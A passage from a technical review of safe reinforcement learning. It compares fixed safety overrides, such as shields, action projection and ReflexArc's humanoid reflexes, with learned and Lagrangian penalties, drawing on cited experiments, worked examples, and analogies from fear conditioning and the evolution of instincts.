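Let $P(s'\mid s,a)$ be the original transition probabilities, and suppose the override picks a substitute $\tilde a$ with probability $\psi(\tilde a\mid s)$. The agent then faces the transition probabilities

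$$
P'(s'\mid s,a)=
\begin{cases}
P(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if } a \text{ is safe in } s\\
\sum_{\tilde a}\psi(\tilde a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,\tilde a) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

and the rewards change in the same way. These probabilities still depend only on the present state and the agent's proposal, so the combined system is a Markov decision process like any other. If an algorithm comes with a proof that it converges in every such process, it also converges in this one. The algorithm needs no modification and doesn't have to know that the override exists.

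The argument holds only if the agent can observe everything the override depends on. The tank's shield also depends on how long the valve has been open or closed. An agent that sees only the water level would find that the same proposal sometimes works and sometimes doesn't, for no visible reason, so its state has to include the shield's memory.

The override must also stay the same throughout training, or convergence needs a separate proof. SOOPER's cautious policy intervenes less often as its model improves, so its exploring policy learns in an environment that keeps changing.

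### When many proposals lead to the same action

Convergence proofs of this kind give little information about speed, and they mostly cover agents with a table of separate estimates. An agent with continuous actions usually has two neural networks. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* estimates the value of each action in each state. Training shifts the actor's proposal in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, so it depends on the slope of that estimate. Overrides that project can make this slope zero.

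In the earlier numerical example, with a sensitivity of $(2,1)$ and a limit of 2, the safety layer corrected the proposal $(1,1)$ to $(0.6,0.8)$. It also corrects $(1.6,1.3)$ and $(2.6,1.8)$ to $(0.6,0.8)$, because all three proposals lie on the line perpendicular to the boundary at that point. The executed action is the same in each case, so the next state and reward are too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*.

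Suppose the best action is $(0.2,0.6)$, which is safe and lies further along the same line. An actor that proposes $(2.6,1.8)$ should move towards it. But small steps in that direction change nothing the agent can observe, so a perfect critic assigns the same value to every proposal between $(2.6,1.8)$ and the boundary. The actor can still learn to move parallel to the boundary, but it gets no signal to cross it.

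Random replacement doesn't trap an agent at the boundary in this way, because it spreads the executed actions over the whole safe region. This may be one reason it did better than projection in the benchmark. Krasowski and colleagues suggest another possible reason, which is that projecting an action onto the boundary often leads to a state with few safe actions, and several corrections in a row can leave almost none.

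### Putting the correction in the policy or in the environment

Since a projection is a formula, the designer can also make it the final layer of the actor network. The critic then evaluates only safe actions, and the actor learns through the projection, using the chain rule to calculate how changing the proposed action would change the executed one. This seems to give the learner more information than an override hidden in the environment.

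Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both arrangements. For some algorithms, such as A2C with its stochastic policy and a critic that values states instead of actions, the whole course of learning is also the same. A state's value doesn't depend on whether the correction counts as part of the policy, and both arrangements use the probability of the original proposal in the update. From the same starting point, they therefore produce identical networks after every update.

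They differ for algorithms such as TD3, which learn a single definite action for each state. With the projection inside the policy, the actor multiplies the critic's slope by a matrix that records how the executed action responds to the proposal. For one flat boundary with sensitivity $g$, the matrix is

$$
J=I-\frac{g\,g^\top}{g^\top g}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&-0.4\\-0.4&0.8\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{for } g=(2,1)
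$$

If the critic's slope points towards $(-2,-1)$, straight back into the safe region, the product is $(0,0)$ and the actor doesn't move. If the slope points towards $(-1,0)$, the product is $(-0.2,0.4)$, which runs along the boundary. Where two boundaries meet in a corner, the matrix is zero and learning stops.

Aliasing affects both arrangements, but it does more damage when the override is inside the policy, because the slope is then exactly zero at every update. When the override is in the environment, the slope disappears only if the critic is perfect. A real critic tends to blur the edge between the safe region and the plateau beyond it, which leaves some slope for the actor to follow.

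Experiments on four simulated tasks agree with this. Markgraf and colleagues trained each version seven times. On a pendulum, TD3 did about equally well with the projection in either place. On a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy management, it did clearly better with the projection in the environment. Several runs with the projection in the policy failed to converge on these tasks. A2C gave the same results either way, as the proof requires.

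The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, such as $w\lVert a-a^*\rVert^2$, where $a$ is the proposal, $a^*$ the executed action and $w$ a weight. With $w=1$, the three aliased proposals receive penalties of 0.2, 1.25 and 5, which makes them distinguishable to the learner again. A constant penalty separates safe proposals from unsafe ones but leaves the unsafe ones indistinguishable from one another. Markgraf and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which proportional penalties often did better than constant ones, and a later confirmation on real quadrotors.

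A penalty on the reward doesn't help when the projection is inside the policy, because its gradient passes through the same matrix and disappears. The designer has to add a term that bypasses the projection. One option is to penalise the distance between the proposed and executed actions directly during training, but this draws proposals only as far as the boundary of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues also train a second critic to predict all future corrections, which can draw proposals into the interior.

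With the better of these two terms, learning through the policy matched or beat the penalised environment version on every task, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. In the navigation task, where the shortest path runs close to the obstacles, every remedy slightly reduced A2C's reward. A policy that acts partly at random can avoid the penalty only by keeping some distance from the boundary, so in such a task, reducing interventions also reduces reward. These comparisons used the best of four penalty weights for each method, so an untuned penalty may do worse.

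### A policy that cancels the reflex

In all these cases the override determines the final action, and the policy can only trigger it more often. On a humanoid robot, however, the policy can counteract the override. The robot needs its policy for balance, so the policy and the reflex have to drive the same joints at the same time.

Wang and colleagues built ReflexArc for a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid with 29 controlled joints. The robot wears pressure-sensitive fabric patches on its wrists, elbows, knees, chest, back and feet. Each patch has 128 sensing points and takes 300 readings a second. The detector must recognise a collision from the first reading, because waiting for two or three more would take too long. It checks for a compact group of neighbouring points that respond at once, since vibration from the robot's own movement spreads more widely.

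A solver then computes a new whole-body pose in less than 4 milliseconds. This pose moves the struck point away from the contact while keeping the supporting feet in place and the centre of mass nearly still horizontally. The command reaches the motors within 10 milliseconds of the collision. The learned policy updates only every 20 milliseconds, so a reflex that had to pass through it could start up to 20 milliseconds later.

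To test the effect of this delay, Wang and colleagues had the robot swing its arm down onto a box with a force sensor on top. They ran the reflex once at full speed and once with an extra 20 milliseconds of delay. The delay raised the first peak of the force from 14.25 to 21.64 newtons. The *impulse*, the force added up over the contact, rose from 0.1225 to 0.2632 newton-seconds. The fast reflex pulled the arm back while the force was still building up, and the delayed one acted after most of the impact had passed. Twenty milliseconds is the longest wait for the next policy update, and the average wait after a collision at a random moment would be about ten, so the typical benefit may be smaller. The paper gives one value for each condition and no spread.

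A fast reflex isn't enough if the policy then reverses the movement. Designers train humanoid policies to follow a reference motion and to resist pushes, so such a policy corrects a withdrawal as if it were a tracking error. If the reference elbow angle is 40 degrees and the reflex adds 25, the policy receives a reading of 65 degrees and drives the joint back towards 40, and so towards the obstacle.

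The remedy hides the reflex from the policy. If $\Delta q$ is the change in joint angles that the reflex commands and $s$ the robot's observed state, the motors receive

$$
a_{\text{exec}}=\pi(s-\Delta q)+\Delta q
$$

In the example, the policy receives an elbow angle of 40 degrees and commands 40, and the motors receive 65. This satisfies both the policy's task and the reflex. The subtraction didn't fully solve the problem, because a sudden withdrawal also changes the robot's speed and balance, and the policy learned to compensate in less direct ways. Wang and colleagues therefore added a training penalty for any difference between the policy's output and what it would have been without the reflex. A simulator makes this comparison possible. They call the whole step *transparency*.

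The policy still has to train with reflexes, since it must keep the robot upright while the body moves in ways it didn't command. During a reflex, the reward measures tracking against the shifted pose, so the policy isn't penalised for leaving the withdrawal alone. Collisions are rare in ordinary training, so the designers store the moments when they occur and train the policy on them in separate rounds. After the withdrawal, the policy has to walk the robot away from the obstacle. A further reward, based on recordings of people, encourages natural steps.

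Wang and colleagues removed one part at a time to measure what each contributes. The *compensation score* is positive if the policy works against the reflex and negative if the policy reinforces it. The withdrawal is the average distance held between 0.2 and 1 second after contact.

| Version | Compensation score | Withdrawal held | Impulse in the first 0.1 s | Robot survives | Hits the obstacle again |
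|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | −9.1% | 11.06 cm | 3.42 N s | 99.2% | 59.4% |
| Without transparency | 29.7% | 6.74 cm | 4.22 N s | 99.2% | 58.3% |
| Without reflexes in training | 25.0% | 5.65 cm | 4.34 N s | 82.0% | 90.9% |
| Without the learned retreat | −8.7% | 7.03 cm | 3.63 N s | 77.3% | 88.0% |

Without transparency, the policy cancelled part of the withdrawal, and the robot held only about 60 per cent of the distance. The first blow was also harder, but the robot survived just as often and hit the obstacle again no more often, so a designer who looked only at those two outcomes would miss the effect of transparency. Even the complete system touched the obstacle again in more than half of the trials. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether these figures come from the robot or the simulator, so the figures are better evidence of the relative importance of the parts than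 of how hard a real robot would hit something.

Making an override transparent to the policy is almost the opposite of punishing the policy for blocked proposals. A shield intervenes because the agent proposed something unsafe, so the agent can learn from the intervention. ReflexArc's reflex responds to a contact that the policy often could not have foreseen, and a policy that learned to anticipate or correct the reflex would only interfere with it. The best way to inform the learner therefore depends on whether its own choice triggered the override.

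### Interrupting a movement partway through

Bresa creates another record-keeping problem because its override can stop an action that has already begun. A network called the *safety critic* checks the risk of each small step, and when it interrupts a movement, a separate recovery policy chooses the next one.

Zhang and colleagues record an interrupted movement under the distance it actually covered. If the policy selects a movement of 3 units and the interruption comes after 1.2, the agent records the result under 1.2. If it used 3, the same entry would cover movements of different lengths, depending on when the interruption came. This resembles crediting the executed action, but an interrupted movement still starts in the direction the policy chose, so it is probably closer to the proposed action than a random substitute would be.

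The fast checks also change what the safety critic needs to learn. Almost all the movements it evaluates are small steps, but collecting training examples with movements of all sizes yields mostly large ones. When Zhang and colleagues collected examples this way, the critic started out poorly and learning suffered considerably. In the navigation task, they corrected this by shrinking a quarter of the sampled movements to the size of a single step.

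In the contact task, a robot arm had to explore a maze by touch alone, pushing a 30-millimetre peg through a 50-millimetre-wide channel with three loose balls in it. The arm had to touch the walls, so an override that stopped it at every contact would have made the task impossible. Zhang and colleagues report fewer violations in both tasks than with an otherwise similar method that checked the risk only once per movement. However, Bresa's safety critic keeps learning during training, so the override changes and the convergence argument for a fixed override doesn't apply.

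### Taking the protection away

Whether a shielded agent is safe on its own depends partly on whether it was punished during training for proposing actions the shield blocked. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that the shield has to stay in either case. Without punishment, the agent's best policy can include unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Even with punishment, the final policy may include unsafe actions that the agent didn't propose often enough to learn to avoid.

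In the tank example, an agent trained on executed actions proposes "open" every time the tank is at 94 litres. The shield gives it a perfect safety record, but without the shield the agent can flood the floor the first time nobody is drawing water. This problem can be detected from the number of interventions, but not from the safety record.

In the quadrotor benchmark, discrete PPO agents that had learned from executed actions needed the override at 82 per cent of steps, so removing it would have changed most of what they did. For agents that had learned with a penalty, the figure rounded to zero. This doesn't prove that they would have been safe without the override. An agent that needs an intervention in nearly one episode in ten could still complete 30 test episodes without one. The override may also have kept the agents away from states they had never learned to handle.

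Some agents do stay safe after their shield is switched off. Carr, Jansen and colleagues found this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2023), with agents trained on tasks where rewards were rare and they could see only part of their surroundings. They suggest using a shield to get learning started, and dropping it later if it is too cautious.

The two positions are compatible, because Alshiekh and colleagues deny that safety is guaranteed, while Carr and colleagues report that it occurred in the tasks they tried. The starting estimates may explain part of the difference. In the tank, every reward is negative, so an untested action's estimate of 0 is higher than the values the agent has learned. If the only reward is a positive one at the goal, the agent learns positive values for the safe route, and an untested action's 0 is lower. Such an agent keeps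 to the safe route out of habit, without having learned that the alternatives are dangerous. If the route is blocked, or the agent starts somewhere new, the habit may no longer protect it. With neural networks, the estimates for untested actions also depend on how the network generalises, which is hard to predict.

### Avoidance that preserves fear

Protection from a danger can also keep people from seeing evidence that it has passed. Normally, fear of a cue that used to precede a shock fades when the cue appears repeatedly without one, which psychologists call *extinction*. Extinction can fail if the person does something each time that would have prevented the shock.

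Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs*. Volunteers first learned that certain cues preceded an electric shock and that they could cancel the shock with a simple response. The experimenters then presented one of the cues repeatedly without the shock, and only some volunteers could make the response during this phase. Later, when nobody could make the response, those who had been able to use it during the phase without shocks still expected a shock and sweated more at the cue. In the other group, the fear had largely faded.

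A standard model of conditioning accounts for this result. It assumes that people learn from the difference between what happens and what all the present signals together predict:

$$
\Delta V_{\text{cue}}=\eta\,\big[\,\text{outcome}-(V_{\text{cue}}+V_{\text{response}})\,\big]
$$

Let a shock count as 1 and its absence as 0. If the cue has a value of 0.8 and the volunteer does not respond, the absence of a shock produces an error of −0.8, and the fear declines. If the volunteer makes a response with a value of −0.8, the two values cancel out. The model then predicts no shock and none comes, so the error is zero and the volunteer learns nothing about the cue, however often this happens.

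The closest engineering counterpart is an agent that is penalised when the shield blocks a harmless action. In the household that always draws at least half a litre a second, the shield stops the agent from opening the valve at 94 litres, although doing so would be harmless, and the penalty teaches the agent not to try. Because the valve never opens at that level, the agent never gathers the evidence that would correct the shield's model, and like the volunteer it goes on avoiding something harmless.

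An unpunished agent makes the opposite error, because it never learns that a dangerous action is dangerous. In both cases the override prevents the test that would show whether the action is dangerous. The volunteers could have tested this safely, because the experimenters had already switched off the shock. An agent near a real hazard can't assume that testing is safe, and if the shield's model is right, it could get the missing evidence only by having an accident.

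## When a fixed override does better than a learned penalty

An agent with a learned penalty discovers dangers mainly by having accidents, and an override can prevent many of them. The case for an override is based on five claims about penalties, each with exceptions that matter in practice.

### Five weaknesses of a penalty

An agent has to incur a penalty at least once, and usually several times, before it can learn from it. An agent learning to control the hot-water tank, for example, has to let it overflow. Dalal and colleagues point out that even a carefully shaped reward doesn't change this. The accidents can happen in simulation, though, where an agent can overflow a tank a thousand times before it controls a real one.

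A learned penalty is a weak safeguard when a hazard can destroy the agent before it has learned to avoid it. If an agent needs 20 violations to learn, and each violation destroys it with probability 0.1, its chance of surviving all 20 is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 per cent. An engineer can copy the data from a wrecked robot into its replacement, so this weakness is more serious for animals than for machines, unless the accident also hurts people.

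An agent has few chances to learn from rare harms. If an action causes harm once in 1,000 tries, an agent that takes it 1,000 times has a 37 per cent chance of never seeing the harm, and it needs 20,000 tries on average to collect 20 examples. The agent also gradually forgets the harms it has seen. With a learning rate of 0.1, and ignoring later rewards, a single harm of −100 lowers the action's estimated value from 0 to −10. After 22 harmless tries the estimate rises to about −1, and after 44 it understates the true average harm of −0.1. Storing past accidents and replaying them during training slows this forgetting but doesn't provide examples of accidents that haven't happened.

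A penalty can also be too small, so that the agent risks an accident for the sake of the reward. A larger penalty can prevent this, but Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, warn that if the penalty is too high, the agent might not learn anything at all. Suppose an inexperienced agent has a 5 per cent chance of an accident on the way to a goal worth 1. With a penalty of 100, the attempt is worth $0.95 - 5 = -4.05$ and standing still is worth 0, so the agent stops trying before it has become skilful enough for the attempt to be worthwhile.

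Somebody has to tune the weight of the penalty, unless a *Lagrangian* method does it automatically by raising the weight for as long as the measured harm exceeds a budget. However, these methods respond only to harm that has already been measured.

### A break-even point

These weaknesses have to be set against the reward that an override forgoes when it blocks something useful. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent with a penalty commits 20 violations before it has learned to avoid them, and each costs 100. An override prevents all of them but forgoes 0.5 of reward in every episode. If $N$ is the number of violations, $C$ the cost of each and $f$ the forgone reward, the two break even after

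$$T^*=\frac{N\,C}{f}=\frac{20\times100}{0.5}=4{,}000\ \text{episodes}$$

Over a shorter period the override is cheaper, and over a longer one the penalty is. Two more quantities make the calculation more realistic. Building the override costs something, which we can call $K$, and an agent that has finished learning may still commit violations at some rate $\rho$ per episode. Then

$$T^*=\frac{N\,C-K}{f-\rho\,C}$$

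| Case | Break-even |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 4,000 episodes |
| Building the override costs 1,500 | 1,000 episodes |
| The trained agent still has one violation in 400 episodes | 8,000 episodes |
| The trained agent still has one violation in 200 episodes | Never; the override stays cheaper |

The last two rows show that a small remaining risk can matter more than all the accidents during training. The number of robots also matters. A hundred robots that pool their experience incur the 20 violations once as a group, but each forgoes 0.5 per episode, so they reach the original break-even point after 40 episodes each.

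The formula assumes that some finite amount of reward would compensate for the harm of a violation. If none would, $C$ has no finite value and there is no break-even point. There is also no break-even point if the override increases reward, because $f$ is then negative. This happened in several of the experiments that compare overrides with penalties.

### Early experiments

In one test by Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot in a nine-by-nine grid had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. An unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward, while a shielded agent and an unshielded one without the large penalties both did. The shielded agent also learned faster, partly because it submitted a ranking of three actions and could update up to four estimates from one step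 when the shield rejected some of them.

Penalties could be harmful even with a shield. In a larger grid with a moving opponent, the only agent to find the best path was a shielded one that ranked three actions and received no penalty for proposing actions the shield blocked. The benefits of shielding varied between tasks. Unshielded agents eventually learned an optimal policy for the water tank, but they took much longer. In the video game *Seaquest*, the shield controlled when a submarine had to surface for oxygen, and it prevented violations without changing the score.

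In a more systematic comparison, Dalal and colleagues penalised an agent whenever it came within a certain margin of a wall, and tried six margins with ten runs each. The penalty was 1 in the ball tasks and 1,000 in the spaceship tasks, which matched the scale of the ordinary rewards. A significant share of episodes still ended in a violation at every margin. The best margin differed from task to task, with no pattern that would help a designer choose one.

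The safety layer prevented all violations and also improved the reward. In the spaceship tasks, the agent earned nothing until it reached the target, and touching a wall ended the episode. Without the layer, most episodes ended too early for the agent to learn anything about the target. Penalties made this problem worse, and agents trained with them finished with highly negative returns. With the layer, the agent stayed in flight long enough to find the target by chance and then learned how to get there. An override can therefore speed up learning by making episodes last longer. But Dalal and colleagues varied only the penalty's margin, not its size, and a smaller penalty might have done less damage in the spaceship tasks.

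### Shields against constrained learners

More recent experiments compare shields with stronger baselines than a fixed penalty. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) tests a shield with a violation budget, similar to the robust shields described earlier but with known transition probabilities. It compares the shield with PPO without protection, a Lagrangian version of PPO, and *constrained policy optimisation*, which tries to keep the policy within the budget at every update.

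The shielded agent stayed within the permitted risk throughout training in all the environments, which ranged from an 81-state grid to a Pacman game with more than 100,000 states in its safety model. Both constrained methods seemed to learn the constraint, but the shielded agent earned clearly more reward than either in every environment. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that the constrained methods converge slowly when the safety requirement is very strict.

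A learner has little evidence in such cases. In one task, an agent manages a buffer for streaming media, and the probability that it uses the fast download setting more than 20 times in a 40-step episode must not exceed 0.1 per cent. Training lasts for 25,000 steps, or 625 episodes. A policy exactly at the limit would be expected to commit less than one violation during training, so an agent that counts violations can't tell whether it complies.

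In these experiments, the shielded agent learned slightly more slowly than unprotected PPO in most environments and much more slowly in the two versions of a task called Bridge Crossing. In that task, the agent has to cross a 20-by-20 grid with lava in it, and 4 per cent of its moves go in a wrong direction. One step beside the lava carries a 1.3 per cent chance of slipping in, which exceeds the risk budget of 1 per cent for the whole episode. Unprotected PPO almost immediately learned to walk straight ahead, a route that breaks this limit. The shielded agent had a harder problem because it had to find the bridge or a long way round, and the shield also required it to choose how to divide its risk budget.

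### The same danger test as an override and as a penalty

If an override and a penalty use the same warning signal, any difference between them must come from how they use it. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this comparison. Its agents balance a simulated pendulum, a pole on a cart, or a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. At each decision, the agent chooses a command and how long to hold it before checking the system again. Longer intervals reduce communication and earn more reward, but give the machine more time to tip over.

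A simple formula predicts the angle at the end of the chosen interval. In one version, a prediction beyond a fixed limit triggers an override, which substitutes a command from a classical controller and shortens the interval to the minimum. In the Lagrangian version, the same prediction only costs the agent $\lambda$ points. After each update, the weight changes according to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\big(\lambda+0.01\,(g-0.01),\;0,\;\lambda_{\max}\big)$$

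where $g$ is the measured danger and 0.01 the permitted amount. The clip keeps $\lambda$ between zero and a maximum. If every step is dangerous and $g$ equals 1, $\lambda$ still needs about 100 updates to rise by 1.

The table gives averages over three training runs for the version of each agent that did best during training. The last column shows the Lagrangian agent's results at the end of training.

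| Task | Average interval with the override | Average interval with the Lagrangian penalty | Lagrangian: time steps beyond the limit | Same, at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.304 s | 7.95% | 43.49% |
| Pole on a cart | 0.308 s | 0.149 s | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Quadrotor | 0.281 s | 0.188 s | 35.40% | 59.35% |

The agent with the override held its commands for longer and had no reported violations in any task. On the cart, the Lagrangian agent avoided violations by choosing intervals half as long. On the quadrotor, it had many violations even though its intervals were shorter. Haroon and colleagues explain that a soft penalty makes an agent cautious about choosing long intervals, while an override lets it choose them without risking a fall.

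A violation in these figures is a time step with the angle beyond the override's threshold, which is less serious than a crash. Haroon and colleagues say the override has zero violations "by construction", but their proof shows only that a weighted combination of errors shrinks under the backup controller in a linearised model. They acknowledge that the angle itself could still grow for a moment. The override agents also got worse with further training, and on the quadrotor their average interval fell to 0.151 seconds by the end, compared with 0.132 for the Lagrangian agents.

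The penalties also differed. Agents with the override lost 100 points each time they triggered it, so the experiment compared an override plus a large fixed penalty with an adaptive penalty alone. On the quadrotor, long intervals earned up to 16 points per decision, and a slowly rising $\lambda$ may have been too small to outweigh that reward for much of training. A third group with the fixed penalty and no override would have shown how much the override contributed.

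### Lava, pursuers and pedestrians

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that adds shields to ordinary training programs, and demonstrates it in two small grid worlds with five runs per setting. In one world, an agent on slippery tiles gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for sliding into lava. Agents with shields that permitted a risk of 1 or 0.1 per cent earned high reward early in training and had few accidents. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training.

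The agent may have had these accidents because its reward favoured a risky route, rather than because it failed to learn. Suppose a short route has an accident risk of $p$, and a safe one takes ten steps longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, the safe route is worth $0.99^{10}\approx0.90$ and the short one $1-2p$, so the short route is better whenever $p$ is below about 5 per cent. An agent that slides into the lava once in 25 attempts could therefore be maximising its reward. A larger penalty would then reduce the accidents, but Pranger and Könighofer tried only one size.

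The other world contains an adversary that catches the agent if it gets too close. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid it effectively, collected little reward, and kept getting caught at a steady rate. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal. Its shield was built for the worst possible pursuer, although the actual adversary followed a fixed patrol route, and the agent could still do its task despite this extra caution.

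*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* includes both a fixed penalty and a Lagrangian baseline, and it has the most careful tuning of the penalty. The size of the penalty was chosen from a sweep with five runs per setting on each of two maps. The agent drives through a simulated town, where children may be on the shortest route during school hours. It chooses among *options*, short courses of action such as driving to the next junction on the left.

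The shield needs an estimate of how likely each option is to finish without a violation. A safety critic similar to Bresa's learns this from single steps. If the option continues after the present step, the critic's new target is $p$, the probability that the present step is safe, times its estimate for the rest of the option. If the option ends there, the target is $p$. An option with three remaining steps, each 90 per cent safe, gets a value of $0.9^3\approx0.73$. The shield then weights the options by these values, as a probabilistic logic shield weights single actions.

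On the larger map, the shielded agent that trained its critic while learning the task had 83 per cent fewer violations than the Lagrangian agent, averaged over ten runs. The agent with the fixed penalty also had few violations, but it never learned to reach the goal. On the smaller map, the car repeats its last move with probability 0.3, even if the agent chooses to turn. All the methods learned to reach the goal there. Shielding with a critic trained during the task reduced violations by 80 per cent compared with the Lagrangian method and 79 per cent compared with the fixed penalty. Training the critic beforehand raised both reductions to 99 per cent, but the 80 and 79 per cent figures are a fairer comparison because the pretrained critic had extra experience of the map.

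### The override knew more

The main objection to these experiments is that the designers gave the override information about a danger that the penalised agent had to discover. We would expect an agent with a map of the lava to fall in less often than one without, so the difference in results might be due mostly to the map and very little to the override.

| Comparison | What the override had | What the penalised agent had |
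|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues, grid worlds | An exact model of walls, bombs and the opponent | Penalties for unsafe actions |
| Dalal and colleagues | A model learned from 1,000 random episodes per task | Penalties near the walls |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | The probabilities of all moves that affect safety | A cost signal and a limit |
| Pranger and Könighofer | A model generated from the environment's own definition | A loss of 1 per accident |
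| *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* | A correct safety rule and error-free sensors for neighbouring cells | Its position, the school hours and a signal for violations |
| Haroon and colleagues | A one-step danger test and a ready-made backup controller | The same danger test |

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs an approximate model of the danger. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe knowing the safety dynamics as a strong assumption. In Pranger and Könighofer's grid worlds, the model can't be wrong because the software generates it from the same description that defines the world.

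Only Haroon and colleagues gave both agents the same warning. Even there, the override had an advantage because its classical controller could already stabilise the machine, while the Lagrangian agent had to learn how to respond to the warning.

A designer who has a model of the danger can also use it to improve a penalty. The agent could train in a simulator built from the model and have its accidents there, or start with value estimates that already reflect the risks. It could also receive a penalty for the calculated risk of every step, so that it learns from near misses without having to wait for accidents. None of the comparisons in the table tested an agent with all these advantages.

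Engineers often have the knowledge an override needs, such as how fast a tank fills or how far a car travels while braking, and there is little reason to leave it out of the system. An override applies this knowledge from the first step of training and, if the model is sound, can guarantee safety, which a penalty can't do. The experiments give good reason to use a reliable model of danger when one exists, but weaker evidence that an override uses it better than the best possible penalty would.

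A fair comparison would need to do the following.

- Give the penalised agent the same model, including any backup controller, in a form it can learn from.
- Count the samples and accidents that went into building the override. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that with their method, violations could still occur while somebody estimates the risks. The millions of simulated steps behind their later robust shield would count too.
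- Tune the penalty over a wide range, and plot reward against violations for every setting.
- Test the override and the penalty for triggering it separately and together.
- Repeat everything with a model that is wrong. Haroon and colleagues changed the masses of their machines by up to 30 per cent. On a lighter cart, the override was active in 14 per cent of steps and the average interval fell by 37 per cent, but every episode still finished safely.

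### Where a penalty is the better choice

A designer can penalize harm without knowing what causes it, as long as the harm can be measured. For example, a penalty for residents' complaints would discourage the scalding water that the tank's shield permits, along with other problems that nobody thought of when writing the rule. If the hazards are unknown, the agent can learn about them only through this kind of feedback.

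In other cases the hazards are well known, but nobody can compute a usable override. Pranger and Könighofer's software lists every state explicitly, so it only works on small models. Haroon and colleagues used a backup controller on a quadrotor that can move in all directions and has twelve state variables. At the shortest interval they allowed, 0.04 seconds, the controller was unstable in the linear model, and errors in the worst direction grew by 19 per cent with each update. The override still operated, but without the proof that had covered the simpler machines.

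A Lagrangian agent did just as well on this task. It had no violations and held its commands for 0.311 to 0.312 seconds on average, compared with 0.302 for the agent trained with the override. The comparison rests on one training run, so the small difference means little. But the result suggests that using a penalty does not inevitably lead to violations as frequent as those on the simpler quadrotor, where the Lagrangian agent violated the constraint in 35 per cent of steps. Haroon and colleagues had switched to SAC, a learning algorithm that favours varied actions, and they think this kept the policy away from the limit.

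Finally, some harms are acceptable in exchange for something else. The tank's three-second rule only limits wear on the valve, but the shield enforces it as strictly as the ban on flooding. If the agent could close the valve after one second, causing a little more wear, it could safely open it at up to 97 litres instead of 93, since $97+2=99$. A designer could keep the shield for overflows and penalise wear instead. Energy use, passenger discomfort and small delays are similar, and few people would want a proof that they never exceed some limit.

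### When evolution should fix a response

Evolution has also produced both fixed and learned ways of avoiding harm. Grbic and Risi mention that rats avoid a compound found in carnivore urine even if they have never encountered a carnivore. But rats learn which foods make them ill. Why did the first response evolve to be fixed and the second to depend on learning?

The biologist David Stephens showed in a 1991 model that the value of learning depends on when the environment changes, not just on whether it changes. If a cue means danger in every generation, a fixed response does well and avoids the time and mistakes that learning involves. If the cue's meaning changes between generations but stays the same during one animal's life, learning does better. If the meaning changes so quickly that past experience doesn't predict present danger, learning doesn't help. Aimee Dunlap and Stephens later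 let populations of fruit flies evolve under different combinations of these conditions, and the results agreed with the theory.

The break-even calculation can express part of this. Suppose that a cue is dangerous in a proportion $p$ of generations, and an animal meets it $n$ times in its life. An animal with a fixed avoidance response loses $f$ at each meeting in generations where the cue is harmless. A learner suffers $k$ bad experiences, each costing $C$, in generations where the cue is dangerous. The fixed response is better on average if

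$$p\,k\,C>(1-p)\,n\,f$$

If one bad experience causes a loss of 100, each unnecessary escape causes a loss of 0.5, and the animal meets the cue 50 times in its life, the fixed response is better when the cue is dangerous in more than 20 per cent of generations. If the animal meets the cue 500 times, the threshold rises to 71 per cent, because the learner has more chances to use what it learned. The threshold is lower if the first experience is usually fatal, because the loss $C$ then includes all the offspring the animal would have had.

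This version is simpler than the evolutionary models. It assumes that a learner avoids danger perfectly after $k$ experiences, and it uses average losses, which ignore the chance that a gene can die out after one bad generation, before conditions improve. It still explains why fixed responses suit dangers that are severe and constant over many generations. The same considerations apply to an engineer deciding what to build into a robot and what to let it learn.

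### Evolved instinct networks

Grbic and Risi reproduced this division of labour in software. Their agent has a policy network that learns during its lifetime and an *instinct network* that changes only between generations. Both receive the same input. The policy proposes a movement $a_p$, and the instinct network supplies its own movement $a_i$ and a signal $s$ between 0 and 1 for each direction. The agent executes

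$$a=s\odot a_p+(1-s)\odot a_i$$

where $\odot$ means that each direction has its own multiplication. If the policy proposes moving 0.1 to the right, the instinct network proposes 0.05 to the left and $s$ is 0.2, the result is $0.2\times0.1-0.8\times0.05=-0.02$, a small step to the left. With $s$ at 1 the policy has full control, and with $s$ at 0 the instinct replaces it.

The agent has to reach one of four goals on a flat area with four forbidden zones. It can't see the goal and has to find it from the reward, but its eight distance sensors detect the zones. In each generation, every candidate takes 2,000 noisy steps per goal while its policy learns, then makes one final attempt. An evolutionary algorithm scores the candidates on that attempt and on all their violations during learning. It then mutates the instinct network, the policy's starting values and its learning rate. The next generation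 doesn't inherit what a policy learned.

The evolved agents learned to reach the goals without entering the forbidden zones, and did better than agents with evolved starting values but no instinct network. This result comes from a single simple task, in which the zones are always dangerous whichever goal the agent is looking for. Under Stephens's model, a fixed response should be useful here because the danger stays constant while the goal changes.

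The distinction between an override and a penalty is less clear for the instinct network, because evolution used penalties to produce the override. Candidates lost 10 points for each step in a forbidden zone, about as many as for 16 steps at the starting position. Many earlier candidates had to incur these penalties so that later ones could learn safely, so the method moves the accidents to an earlier stage, much like training a safety critic in a simulator. Somebody also has to choose the penalty, although evolution has many generations to respond to it, and there is no proof that the finished instinct is safe.

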